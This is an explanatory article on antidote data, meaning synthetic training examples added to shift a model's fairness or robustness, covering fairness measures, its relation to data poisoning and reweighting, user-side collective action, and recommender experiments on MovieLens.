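# Antidote Data: Generating Training Examples to Make Models Fairer and More Robust

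## Training data, fairness and robustness: the ideas needed

Antidote data are artificial training examples that developers add to a dataset to change a chosen aspect of a machine learning model's behavior, for example to make it treat two groups of people more equally or to make it harder to fool. Developers leave the original records and the training algorithm unchanged. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, introduced the term in work on recommender systems, by analogy with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples to damage a model. Later researchers have applied the idea to other kinds of data, including tables of personal records and students' exam answers.

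The approach belongs to supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and has a training set of 10,000 past loan records. Each record holds features of the borrower (income, existing debt, years in the current job) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not). The model is a formula that turns an applicant's features into an estimated probability of repayment, using adjustable numbers called parameters. The bank approves everyone whose estimated probability is above a cut-off, say 0.5. A model that sorts cases into classes is a classifier, and its decision boundary separates the feature values it accepts from those it rejects.

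Training means choosing the model's parameters. To do this, the bank needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. With cross-entropy, a common loss, the loss on a borrower who repaid is minus the natural logarithm of the estimated probability of repayment, so it is 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1. The training algorithm computes the average loss over all 10,000 records, finds a small change to the parameters that would lower it, makes that change, and repeats until the average hardly changes. The bank then checks the trained model on a test set of loans that were not used in training.

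Minimizing the average loss can hurt borrowers who differ from the majority. Suppose 8,000 borrowers are in group A and 2,000 are in group B. The average loss is then 0.8 times group A's average loss plus 0.2 times group B's. Most people in group A draw a salary, so steady monthly deposits are a good sign that they will repay. Many in group B do seasonal work and repay just as reliably out of irregular income. Giving more weight to steady deposits might lower group A's average loss by 0.02 and raise group B's by 0.06. The overall average would still fall by 0.016 − 0.012 = 0.004, so the algorithm would make the change, even though group B's average loss rises by three times as much as group A's falls. If the features predict repayment in the same way in both groups, this conflict does not arise and the relative sizes of the groups matter much less.

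In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to the automated scoring of science tests and show that each group's influence on the parameters is proportional to its share of the training set. High-scoring English language learners wrote less than 1% of the responses in their data, so the model learned what a high-scoring answer looks like almost entirely from other students. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the shares would stay the same. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) note in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* that the decision boundary can follow the larger groups even in large samples.

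*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gave the name "representation disparity" to high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy for a minority, as when speech recognisers fail on minority accents. It also showed that a disparity can grow where there was none. In its simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each and almost equal accuracy. Users quit at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group, and the developer retrains on whoever remains. Chance differences between the groups grow with each round, and after 500 rounds one group has nearly vanished from the data.

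Besides rarity, skewed records can cause problems. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a credit model that maximises total profit but rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the past practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. A model could fit such records perfectly and still be unfair.

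### What counts as fair

Judging whether a model is fair requires choosing a measure of fairness. The invented counts below show how the bank's classifier performs on a test set of 1,000 past loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 600 | 100 |
| of whom the model approves | 540 | 70 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 100 |
| of whom the model approves | 40 | 10 |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion that applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The true positive rate, the share of actual repayers whom the model approves, is 540/600 = 0.90 in group A and 70/100 = 0.70 in group B. The equal opportunity gap is the difference, 0.20. A creditworthy applicant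 in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A (30% against 10%). A gap like this can serve as the target measure that antidote data should improve.

The example has four cells, each containing all the examples that share one group and one label. The true positive rate in group B depends only on the cell of group B borrowers who repaid, which holds just 100 of the 1,000 loans, so the measure is noisy. By the usual formula for sampling error, the gap of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. With 10 such borrowers instead of 100, the margin would be nearly 0.3, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Ferrara argues that auditors should run statistical tests instead of comparing one number with a fixed threshold, because small groups give noisy measures and the groups of most concern are often the smallest.

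A broader requirement is equal error rates across groups. Here the model errs on 100 of the 800 loans in group A (12.5%) and on 40 of the 200 in group B (20%). Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that which errors should be equal depends on whom they harm. In decisions about detention before trial, the worst mistake is to jail an innocent person, so one would equalise false positive rates. In lending, one might care more about false negatives, the deserving applicants whom the bank turns down. Equalising false negative rates is equivalent to equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues call the stricter requirement of equal true positive and equal false positive rates "equalized odds". For models that predict a quantity instead of a class, such as a film rating, Rastegarpanah and colleagues measure unfairness as the variance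 of the groups' mean squared errors.

All these measures assume that the labels can be trusted. Zafar and colleagues warn that in recruiting and lending, the historical decisions may themselves reflect human bias. When nobody can tell which decisions were right, they consider it more useful to compare the groups' approval rates, a criterion known as demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object that even a perfect classifier can fail this test. In the example, the approval rates are 72.5% for group A and 40% for group B, which fails, but a perfect classifier would approve 75% and 50% and would fail too.

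Some of these goals are also incompatible. Suppose the bank gave group B the same true positive rate (0.90) and false positive rate (0.20) as group A. Approved applicants would then repay 93% of the time in group A (540 of 580) but 82% of the time in group B (90 of 110), so approval would be a less reliable sign of repayment in group B. Ferrara describes a general result that two teams proved independently. When the groups' underlying repayment rates differ, no classifier can satisfy equalized odds and also make its predictions equally reliable for both groups, except in very restricted cases.

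Fairness on average across groups does not guarantee fair treatment for any particular person. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets out individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar predictions. The formal version starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and requires that their treatment differ by no more than that distance. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

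The difficulty is choosing the distance that measures how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and conceded that justifying it was among the hardest parts of their framework. Li, Xia and Liu (2023), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, use a simpler yes-or-no rule. Two people are comparable if they have the same label, differ in at most a set number of categories (say, whether they missed past payments), and differ by no more than a set amount in any numerical feature, such as a monthly bill. They may differ freely in gender, race and other sensitive attributes. Hardt and colleagues stress that other features often reveal a sensitive attribute, so deleting it from the records is no substitute for comparing similar people.

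"Individual fairness" usually has Dwork's meaning, that a model should treat similar people similarly. Rastegarpanah and colleagues use the phrase to mean that every user of a recommender system should get equally accurate predictions, whether or not those users are similar.

Group and individual fairness can conflict. A bank could close the gap in the example by lowering the cut-off for group B to 0.4 while leaving it at 0.5 for group A. Two applicants with an estimate of 0.45 would then get opposite answers only because they belong to different groups. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods meant to balance the two and finds that enforcing one strictly often makes the other worse.

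### What counts as robust

A model is robust if it keeps working when conditions are different from or worse than those it was trained under. The term "robustness" covers several separate problems.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model errs, while the correct answer stays the same. A linear model adds up weighted features and, in a lending decision, approves if the total is above zero. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) creates adversarial examples for such models by moving the input straight towards the decision boundary and a little beyond. Suppose a bank scores applicants as 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt − 0.14, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. An applicant with income 0.50 and debt 0.60 scores −0.10 and is refused. If she falsely reports an income of 0.596 and a debt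 of 0.528, her score becomes +0.02 and the bank approves, although her ability to repay has not changed. She would have to misreport her finances by much more to change a robust model's decision. Researchers usually test robustness by measuring accuracy on inputs altered in this way.

The training data may also be corrupt, sometimes by mistake. Online workers labelled the 50,000 training photographs in a benchmark called CIFAR-10N, and Yang and colleagues report that about 9% of the labels were wrong even after a majority vote among three annotators. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the model behave badly. A fraudster might add invented records of borrowers who share some odd feature and always repay, then apply for a loan with that feature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial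 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it covers poisoning, evasion (the general name for attacks through altered inputs) and attacks on privacy in predictive AI. A model is robust to corrupted data if a modest share of bad examples has little effect on its accuracy on clean ones.

A model's accuracy can fall without an attacker if the setting changes. The bank opens branches in a region where group B makes up 80% of applicants instead of 20%. Neither group has changed, but overall accuracy drops from 86% to 81.5% because the model was always less accurate for group B, which is now a larger share of applicants. *ProME* (2026) addresses this kind of shift in group proportions and measures success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model serves worst, which is 80% in this example. As long as the groups themselves stay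 the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below that figure, whatever the mix of applicants.

Models often do badly on a small group because they have learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for the majority but not for that group. Steady monthly deposits were such a pattern in the bank's data. If the bank knows which group each record belongs to, it can give records from small groups more weight in training. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that in many real datasets nobody has recorded the groups, or knows what they are.

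### Where one can intervene

A bank that finds a gap of 0.20 can change the data before training, the training itself, or the model's outputs afterwards. A 2024 survey by Hort and colleagues, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite, covered 341 studies of bias reduction. Of these, 123 worked on the data, 212 on training and 56 on outputs, with some working on more than one.

Changing the outputs takes the least work, since the trained model stays as it is. Hardt and colleagues do it by setting a separate cut-off for each group. This requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides, and Zafar and colleagues object that privacy or anti-discrimination law may forbid that. They instead change the training, so that the algorithm minimises the loss while keeping the difference between the groups' error rates within a small tolerance. Ferrara judges that methods of this kind typically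 reach the best balance between accuracy and fairness, but are tied to a particular type of model.

Methods that change the training data, by contrast, work with any standard learning algorithm. But altering records can destroy useful and legitimate patterns, and Ferrara notes that these methods often lack strong guarantees about the final model's accuracy. Antidote data methods belong to this group, but they add records instead of altering existing ones.

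Some methods calculate the new records directly, and others use a generator, a model or procedure that produces artificial examples resembling real ones. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, one producing examples from random noise and the other learning to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples step by step, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new example. Either can produce borrowers unlike the real ones. The generator error is the distance between the distribution a generator produces and the one it imitates.

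## What antidote data is, and how it relates to poisoning and reweighting

Rastegarpanah and colleagues calculate antidote data by adapting a method that other researchers published in 2016 for designing poisoning attacks on recommender systems. They replace the attacker's goal with a socially useful one. In their version, the owner of a film recommender adds a few invented users whose ratings shift the predictions for real users in the desired direction.

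They argued that adding data to a running system may be easier than changing the data it already holds, and that a third party can do it without the power to change the system's records or algorithm. The method also works for almost any property that varies smoothly with the ratings or the predictions, not only fairness. One of their targets was polarisation, measured by how much the predicted ratings of a film vary between users. They considered both very high and very low polarisation undesirable, so they designed data to push it in either direction, which only required changing a sign in the calculation.

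### The problem in symbols

Let U be the original dataset and V the set of artificial examples. Training on the two together produces a model with parameters

θ(V) = the parameters that minimise the total loss over U ∪ V,

where U ∪ V means all the examples in either set. The developer's problem is then to

choose V from M to minimise F(θ(V), U), subject to |V| ≤ b.

Here F is the target measure, such as the equal opportunity gap, and lower values are better. |V| is the number of artificial examples and b is the budget. M contains the sets of examples the developer is willing to consider, such as those in which every rating lies on the recommender's scale.

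This is a bilevel problem. The developer controls only the outer variable, the data V. The training algorithm sets the inner variables, the model's parameters, to minimise the loss without regard to F. To evaluate a candidate V, the developer has to train a model on it or estimate the result of doing so.

In *Fair Clustering Using Antidote Data*, Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2021) turned the problem round. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled records into groups around a number of centres, and the authors wanted the fewest added points that would make the result fair enough:

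choose V to minimise |V|, subject to F(μ, U) ≤ α.

The clustering algorithm produces the centres μ from U ∪ V, and α is the highest unfairness the developer will accept. This version suits an organisation that must meet a fairness standard, while the first suits one that has set a limit on artificial data. The two are closely connected in practice, because Chhabra and colleagues fix the size of V, look for the best set of that size, and try a larger one if the unfairness still exceeds α.

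Poisoning and antidote data are both cases of machine teaching, a more general problem that Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu described in 2015. A teacher knows the learning algorithm and the model it should produce, and looks for the training set that produces that model with the least effort. In poisoning, the teacher is an attacker who wants a harmful model. Rastegarpanah and colleagues adapted the idea for recommenders and pointed out that Mei and Zhu's framework could extend it to other kinds of model. But the designer of antidote data often knows less than the ideal teacher, because F defines what the model should achieve without specifying the parameters that would achieve it.

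### A model that predicts a single number

In a simple invented example, a model has to predict the same number for 100 people. Group A has 90 people, all with a true value of 0, and group B has 10 people, all with a true value of 10. The prediction that minimizes the average squared error is the mean, 100/100 = 1. The squared error is then 1 for everyone in group A and 81 for everyone in group B.

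To give the two groups equal errors, the developer needs a prediction of 5, halfway between the groups' values. Moving the mean from 1 to m by adding points of value v takes k = 100(m − 1)/(v − m) points. For m = 5 and v = 10, that is 400/5 = 80.

| Points added | Prediction | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error, all 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 of value 10 | 1.82 | 3.3 | 66.9 | 9.7 |
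| 80 of value 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 12 of value 40 | 5.18 | 26.8 | 23.2 | 26.5 |
| 1 of value 405 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The 80 added points resemble real members of group B. If the developer also allows values that no real person has, about 12 points of value 40 are enough, and a single point of value 405 gives exactly the right mean. Realism therefore requires more added points, and the formula enforces only as much of it as the developer writes into the constraint M. Rastegarpanah and colleagues required only that each rating stay within the permitted range, so an invented user could have a combination of tastes that no actual viewer has.

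A budget stated as a number of points can therefore be misleading. One point of value 405 is about 1% of the original data, and it moves the prediction as far as 80 realistic ones. However, a routine check for outliers would delete such extreme points. Realistic points would survive the check, but they have less effect as the real dataset grows. If the population doubled to 180 and 20 people while V stayed at 80 points of value 10, the prediction would fall from 5 to 3.57 and group B's error would rise again, to 41. The developer therefore has to recalculate or at least enlarge V as new records arrive.

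The example also shows why F must ignore the invented people. Suppose the developer computed group B's error over its real and invented members together. Adding 800 invented members with the value 1 would leave the mean at 1, and the model would predict every one of them perfectly. Group B's average error would fall from 81 to 1, because 10 × 81 divided by 810 people is 1. The groups would appear equal, although the predictions for real people would not have changed. Chhabra and colleagues therefore evaluate fairness only on U, and Rastegarpanah and colleagues do the same for polarisation. Computing F on U prevents this problem, but V may still fit chance features of the particular people in U, so a developer also needs a test set of real people whom the method has not used.

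### Copies, weights and new points

The 80 realistic points are all copies of people already in group B. After they are added, the dataset contains 90 zeros and 90 tens. The developer could have obtained the same mean without adding anything, by counting each of the 10 real members of group B nine times. This is reweighting, and it is equivalent to copying for any model that minimises a sum of losses, because nine copies of a record contribute nine times its loss. Duplicated rows fit the definition of antidote data, since someone adds them to change the model's behaviour, but they contain no information that a weight would not convey, so it is simpler to call this reweighting.

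Adding new points can change a model in ways that reweighting cannot. However the developer weights zeros and tens, their mean will lie between 0 and 10, but adding a point with the value 40 can raise it above 10. In a model with many features, artificial examples can push the parameters in directions that no weighting of the real records would produce, for instance by combining features that never occur together in U. They can also fill an empty cell, where there is no record to weight. This extra freedom is useful only if the model learns something true from the invented combinations. When the generator imitates group B closely, adding its examples should have nearly the same effect as weighting group B more heavily, and experiments are needed to show whether the added variety helps beyond that.

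Adding a new example can be described as changing its weight from zero to one. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, explain that an influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, which lets a developer estimate the effect of removing the example without retraining. The same estimate works for an example that is not yet in the data. For the mean, adding a small weight to a point of value v moves the prediction by (v − 1)/100 per unit of weight, which is 0.09 for a point of value 10 and 0.39 for one of value 40. The first added point of value 10 moves the mean by 0.089, close to the estimate. But 80 of them move it by only 4, while the estimate is 7.2, because each new point has less effect on a mean that is already closer to 10. The approximation is therefore good for choosing the next few points, but it predicts the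 effect of a large V poorly.

### Equality by making some people worse off

Equalizing the errors in the example makes predictions much worse for group A, whose error rises from 1 to 25. Because group A contains 90 of the 100 people, the average error rises from 9 to 25. The original model already had the lowest possible average loss on U, so any V that changes the prediction must raise that loss. The same holds generally for training data if training had found the minimum, but the changed model can still predict better for new people. In the fairness experiment of Rastegarpanah and colleagues, predictions of held-out ratings improved for every film genre.

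A developer who stops before the two groups' errors are equal can still narrow the gap substantially, with a much smaller increase in average error. For a prediction of m, the average error is 9 + (m − 1)², which grows slowly as m first moves away from 1. Adding ten points of value 10 cuts group B's error by 14 and raises the average by only 0.7. The remaining 70 points needed for equality cut group B's error by another 42 but raise the average by more than 15.

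Group B at least benefits from what group A loses, but equality can also come from pure levelling down, where the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Suppose the model could make a separate prediction for each group, and that half of group B had the value 5 and half had 15. The best prediction for group B would be 10, with an unavoidable squared error of 25, and group A's error would be 0. Adding 90 invented members of group A with the value 10 would move the prediction for group A from 0 to 5 and raise its error to 25. This would close the gap, but its only effect on real people would be to give the 90 in group A worse predictions.

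Whether a method would choose such a V depends on F. The variance of the groups' errors, which Rastegarpanah and colleagues minimise, would fall to zero here. Every genre improved in their experiment, but minimising the variance does not guarantee this. One measure that Chhabra and colleagues use, social fairness, is the average error of the worst-off group, where error is the squared distance from a person to the nearest centre. In the case just described, it would be 25 before and after, so there would be no reason to add V. Using this measure rules out harm that helps nobody, but it would still allow the trade in the first example, where the worst group's error falls from 81 to 25 while group A's error rises. A developer who finds that rise too large has to add a limit to the problem, such as a ceiling on the average error or on the error of any group.

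### Borderline cases

Many developers of image classifiers add mirror images of their training photographs, since a flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat. They usually add these artificial examples to make the model more accurate overall. The same images become antidote data when someone adds them to change a particular behaviour and measures the result, for instance by flipping only the photographs in a cell where the model does badly.

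In the narrow sense, antidote data are the solution to the bilevel problem, with each point calculated for its effect on F. The wider definition here also includes examples produced by a rule or a generator, where the developer uses F only to choose among the results or check the trained model. It covers most methods for images and text, where calculating individual examples is difficult.

Relabelled data are not antidote data in either sense, because relabelling alters records in U. Changing a label is equivalent to deleting one record and adding another, so it has more effect than adding a record alone. In the example of the mean, changing 40 of group A's zeros to tens would raise the mean to 5, whereas additions alone required 80 tens. But the developer would have overwritten 40 true values, and would need a copy of the originals to check how the change affected the errors for those people.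 A developer who adds antidote data can always undo the change by deleting V.

### Data from outside

So far the developer has chosen V. The people a model affects can also add data, if the model learns from records they supply. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, called for tools that would let people change such systems "from the outside" when the provider does not respond to their needs. They called these tools protective optimization technologies and listed poisoning the training data as one possible method.

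In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) state the task as a bilevel problem. The provider sets its parameters to maximise its own benefit, and the outsiders look for changes to its inputs that take few resources and that benefit the outsiders after the provider retrains. The paper takes this outside approach because most fairness methods assume a cooperative provider, but a provider may have no incentive to cooperate or may not know what people need.

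They tested the idea on a simulated bank with 800 past loans as training data. The aim was to help applicants with little money in their accounts whom the bank had wrongly refused. A group of supporters would take out and repay loans chosen so that the retrained model would make fewer such refusals. The current model had to approve every added loan, since a refused applicant has no chance to repay. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced the wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. When other customers also took out loans before the bank retrained, the reduction was seven.

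The bank also granted more loans to people who would default, and this number rose sharply from the seventh added loan onwards, even though the objective included a term to discourage changes to other applicants' results. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that they shifted harm to the bank, which might respond with its own measures. They also question whether cheaper access to credit helps poor borrowers in the long run.

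The added loans are hard to classify under the definition. They are artificial records in the simulation, but if real supporters carried out the plan, each record would truthfully describe a loan that somebody took out and repaid only to influence the model. It makes sense to count these loans as antidote data in the wide sense, because the supporters choose them for their effect on a target measure, as a developer would.

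Related research on algorithmic collective action studies what a group can achieve when its members coordinate the data they give to a company. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues model a group whose members pool their data, calculate a strategy, and then each modify their own records as instructed. They conclude, from theory and from experiments with language models trained on freelancers' résumés, that a very small fraction of users can exert significant control over a platform's model.

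Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for the People, by the People*, applied this to fairness for a minority. Their collective consists only of minority members, who change some of their own labels from unfavourable to favourable. Ideally, they would change the labels of members who would have received a favourable one had they belonged to the majority. Nobody can observe that, so the collective estimates it, for instance by training a model on majority data alone and checking which of its own members would get a favourable label from that model. In their toy example, unfairness fell from 0.13 to 0.03 while the error rate stayed at 0.15. According to their project page, *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*, this took six label changes.

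On real datasets of criminal records, incomes, photographs and online comments, the benefit grew with the size of the collective and levelled off at about 30% participation. A collective that knew the data of only ten majority members did nearly as well as one that knew the data of all of them, but it had to change more labels. Beyond a certain number of label changes, unfairness rose again, this time disadvantaging the majority.

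Ben-Dov and colleagues also use a theoretical case to show why a minority acting alone cannot in general achieve perfect fairness. They measure unfairness as the average of two gaps between the groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. If the four combinations of group and label form well-separated clusters, and every minority member with an unfavourable label changes it, the model learns to approve the whole minority. The true positive rates then match, but the false positive rate is near 100% for the minority and near zero for the majority, so the measure approaches 0.5. The company could do better, since it can change majority records or adjust the algorithm. In their experiments, though, company-side methods reached perfect fairness only with very high error rates. When the loss of accuracy was small, the minority's method performed comparably.

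All this is relabelling, so it is not antidote data in the strict sense. But it shows what outsiders can do with limited control over a dataset, and adding records would face the same obstacles. One is poor coordination: *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that noise in the members' changes weakens a collective, and that noise in the labels does the most harm. Another is the company's own algorithm. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Theory of collective action* summarises research showing that if the algorithm already uses a fairness-enforcing method, a larger collective is not always more effective.

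Several groups may also try to steer one model at once. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on the success of each group that wants a classifier to associate certain features with certain labels. Roughly, a group can count on success when its share of the data, multiplied by how concentrated its signal is, outweighs the contrary signals from the other groups and from everybody else. Groups reinforce one another if their aims are compatible and cancel each other out if they conflict.

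In the example of the mean, group A might object to the new prediction of 5 and try to restore the old one. It would need 720 realistic points of value 0 to undo the 80 that helped group B, but only 20 impossible points of value −35. This favors whoever cares least about realism. Kulynych and colleagues warn of an arms race in which the participants with the most knowledge and resources win, while the people who most need protection have the least influence.

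### When is it repair and when is it an attack?

Kulynych and colleagues call their method poisoning but say it is not adversarial, because it reduces errors for the target group and protects people from a harmful model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that most research on attacks assumes malicious intent, although some work uses the same techniques to improve fairness.

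A reasonable first test of whether added data repairs a model is to check whether the model makes fewer errors about real people, judged by what they did or would have done, and who bears any new errors. Better results for the target group are not enough, because a fraudster who plants false records to get a loan he never intends to repay also wants better results for a target group, himself. The applicants in the simulation would have repaid, so the added loans corrected mistakes about them, while the fraudster's records create a mistake. By this test the simulated loans were a mixed case, since the bank also lost money.

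The test is harder to apply when people disagree about the correct answers. Some of the suggestions in Ben-Dov and colleagues make the data more accurate, such as patients reporting that they are still in pain when they would otherwise have said they were fine. Others are more doubtful, such as borrowers with no credit history reporting paid rent and utility bills as repaid loans. Paying these bills may be good evidence of reliability, but the bills are not loans, and a bank would regard the records as false. Ben-Dov and colleagues also note that malicious groups could exploit the same methods.

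Whether the developer has agreed to the additions is a separate question from whether they help. A developer who adds antidote data to its own system knows which records are artificial, so it can compute F on U alone and compare models with and without V. If outsiders add records secretly, the developer cannot tell U from V. Its fairness measurements then include the artificial people, which is the error the definition is meant to prevent, and any later mistake caused by the additions will be difficult to trace. Outsiders might reply that they have no other way to correct a company that ignores complaints. That may justify adding the records, but the measurement problem remains until they disclose which records they added.

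A technical defence also cannot easily spare well-meant additions. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Battiloro and colleagues report that, according to this study, such training can impede collectives. The limit that protects individuals' privacy also makes it harder for a small group to change the model, whatever the group's reasons.

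Some people add bad data to make a model worse, as a protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) discusses this as a possible kind of civil disobedience, and a 2026 workshop paper, FAccT's *Common Ground*, lists it beside data strikes, in which users withhold their data. The protesters may have as good a cause as the supporters in the loan simulation, but their data are poison because they want the model to fail. Data added with the owner's permission are not always an antidote. For example, a platform could harm its users by using the method of Rastegarpanah and colleagues to add invented users to its own recommender and increase polarisation, because angry users stay online longer.

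## Calculating which points to add

Finding useful points by trial and error is impractical for all but tiny problems. Ten invented users who each rate 1,000 films amount to 10,000 numbers, and testing each guess requires a full training run. It is much quicker to use one trained model to calculate how a small change in each number would alter the target measure.

### The effect of one invented rating

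Rastegarpanah and colleagues did this for matrix factorisation, a common way of predicting ratings. The system describes each user i by a short list of numbers uᵢ and each film j by a list vⱼ of the same length, four or eight numbers in their experiments. One number might roughly reflect how much a user likes horror, and its counterpart how much horror a film contains. The predicted rating is uᵢ·vⱼ, the sum of the products of matching numbers. Training chooses all the lists to minimise

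Σ (xᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ × (the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the lists),

where the first sum runs over the known ratings xᵢⱼ. The second term, known as regularisation, discourages extreme predictions, and λ sets its strength.

Invented users get lists of their own, but predictions for real users don't use those lists. An invented user can therefore affect the predictions only by changing the films' lists. Each invented rating changes the film's list, which changes the predictions for real users, which in turn change the target measure F. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes with the rating is the product of the rates at these three steps.

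The first link seems to require retraining, but a trained model satisfies a known condition. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to vⱼ is zero, and solving that equation gives

vⱼ = Sⱼ⁻¹ (Σ xᵢⱼuᵢ + Σ x̃ₐⱼũₐ), with Sⱼ = Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ + Σ ũₐũₐᵀ + λI.

The tildes mark invented users and their ratings, and the sums over i cover the real users who rated film j. If invented user a raises her rating of film j slightly, vⱼ moves by Sⱼ⁻¹ũₐ per star. Combining the three links gives

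∂F/∂x̃ₐⱼ = (Σ gᵢⱼuᵢ)ᵀ Sⱼ⁻¹ ũₐ,

where this sum covers all real users and gᵢⱼ is the rate at which F changes with the predicted rating of film j for user i. Only g depends on the developer's goal. For polarisation, it is proportional to how far user i's predicted rating lies above the film's average prediction.

In a made-up example, each list has a single number and λ is 1. Two real users with the numbers 1 and 2 gave a film 2 and 4 stars, and an invented user with the number 2 gave it 5. Then S = 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 and v = (2 + 8 + 10)/10 = 2. The predictions for the real users are 2 and 4, with a variance of 1. Each star taken off the invented rating lowers v by 0.2, and the formula predicts that polarisation will fall by 0.2. If the users' numbers stayed fixed, cutting the rating to 0 would lower v to 1 and the variance to 0.25. The variance would fall by 0.75, but the formula gives five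 times 0.2, or 1.0, so it is reliable only for small steps. The predictions would then be 1 and 2 stars, half what the real users gave.

The formula also ignores that new film lists would change the real users' lists, which would change other films' lists in turn. The full method, projected gradient descent, therefore retrains after every step. It starts from arbitrary invented ratings, trains on real and invented users together, calculates the gradient for every invented rating, and moves each one a little in the direction that improves F. It then sets any rating outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeats until the ratings settle. Small changes cannot improve the final ratings, but a very different set may be better, so the result can depend on the starting ratings.

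### Two shortcuts

The repeated training takes nearly all the computing time. Rastegarpanah and colleagues found that most invented ratings ended up at one of the limits, 0 or 5. In the data for individual fairness, most of the invented users also ended up nearly identical.

The paper uses these patterns in a shortcut that trains once with a single invented user, calculates the gradient for each of that user's ratings, sets each rating to 0 or 5 according to the gradient's sign, and copies the user as many times as the budget allows. A second shortcut skips the training by assuming that Sⱼ⁻¹ũₐ points in the same fixed direction for every film, which is a fair approximation when λ is large enough. The signs then depend only on g and the existing lists, so someone who has those lists needs neither the algorithm nor its settings.

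### The MovieLens experiments

The test data came from MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings that some 6,000 users gave to 4,000 films. For polarisation, the researchers took 1,000 random users and the 1,000 most frequently rated films, with 11% of the possible ratings known. Adding ten invented users, 1% of the total, cut polarisation from 0.55 to 0.29. The root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical error in stars, rose from 0.80 to 0.83 on the known ratings. Invented users who gave every film its average rating, or random ratings, reduced polarisation much less. Raising polarisation was harder. In a system that started at 0.2, adding 2% more users increased it by about 10%.

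A few films with widely varying predictions accounted for much of the original polarisation. Real viewers of *Patch Adams* (1998) mostly gave it about 2 or about 4 stars, but the predictions ranged far beyond any rating that viewers had given. Adding the invented users brought the predictions within the range of the real ratings, but it also gave them a single peak, which hid the real disagreement among viewers.

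The top recommendation changed for 84% of users. This is compatible with the small rise in RMSE, because the system recommends films a user has not rated, and RMSE is calculated only on films the user has rated. RMSE therefore does not measure whether the new recommendations were better or worse.

The fairness experiments give better evidence because the researchers held back 20% of each user's ratings for testing. They used the 1,000 most active users, for whom 36% of the ratings were known. The table shows the variance in error on the held-out ratings between film genres ("group") and between users ("individual").

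| Measure and method | No added users | 5 added | 10 added | 20 added | 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, full descent, random starts | 0.0088 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 |
| Group, first shortcut | 0.0088 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0057 | 0.0058 |
| Individual, full descent, random starts | 0.1087 | 0.1084 | 0.1054 | 0.1157 | 0.1086 |
| Individual, full descent, fixed start | 0.1087 | 0.1083 | 0.0929 | 0.0985 | 0.0968 |
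| Individual, first shortcut | 0.1087 | 0.1084 | 0.0816 | 0.0800 | 0.0830 |

For group unfairness, the full method cut the variance by 60% with five invented users, and documentaries and horror films, which had the largest errors, improved most. For individual unfairness, full descent from random starts barely helped and once made it worse, while the crude shortcut cut the variance by 26%. The best figures, 0.0035 and 0.0800, are slightly optimistic because choosing the best budget required the held-out ratings, but neighbouring budgets gave similar results.

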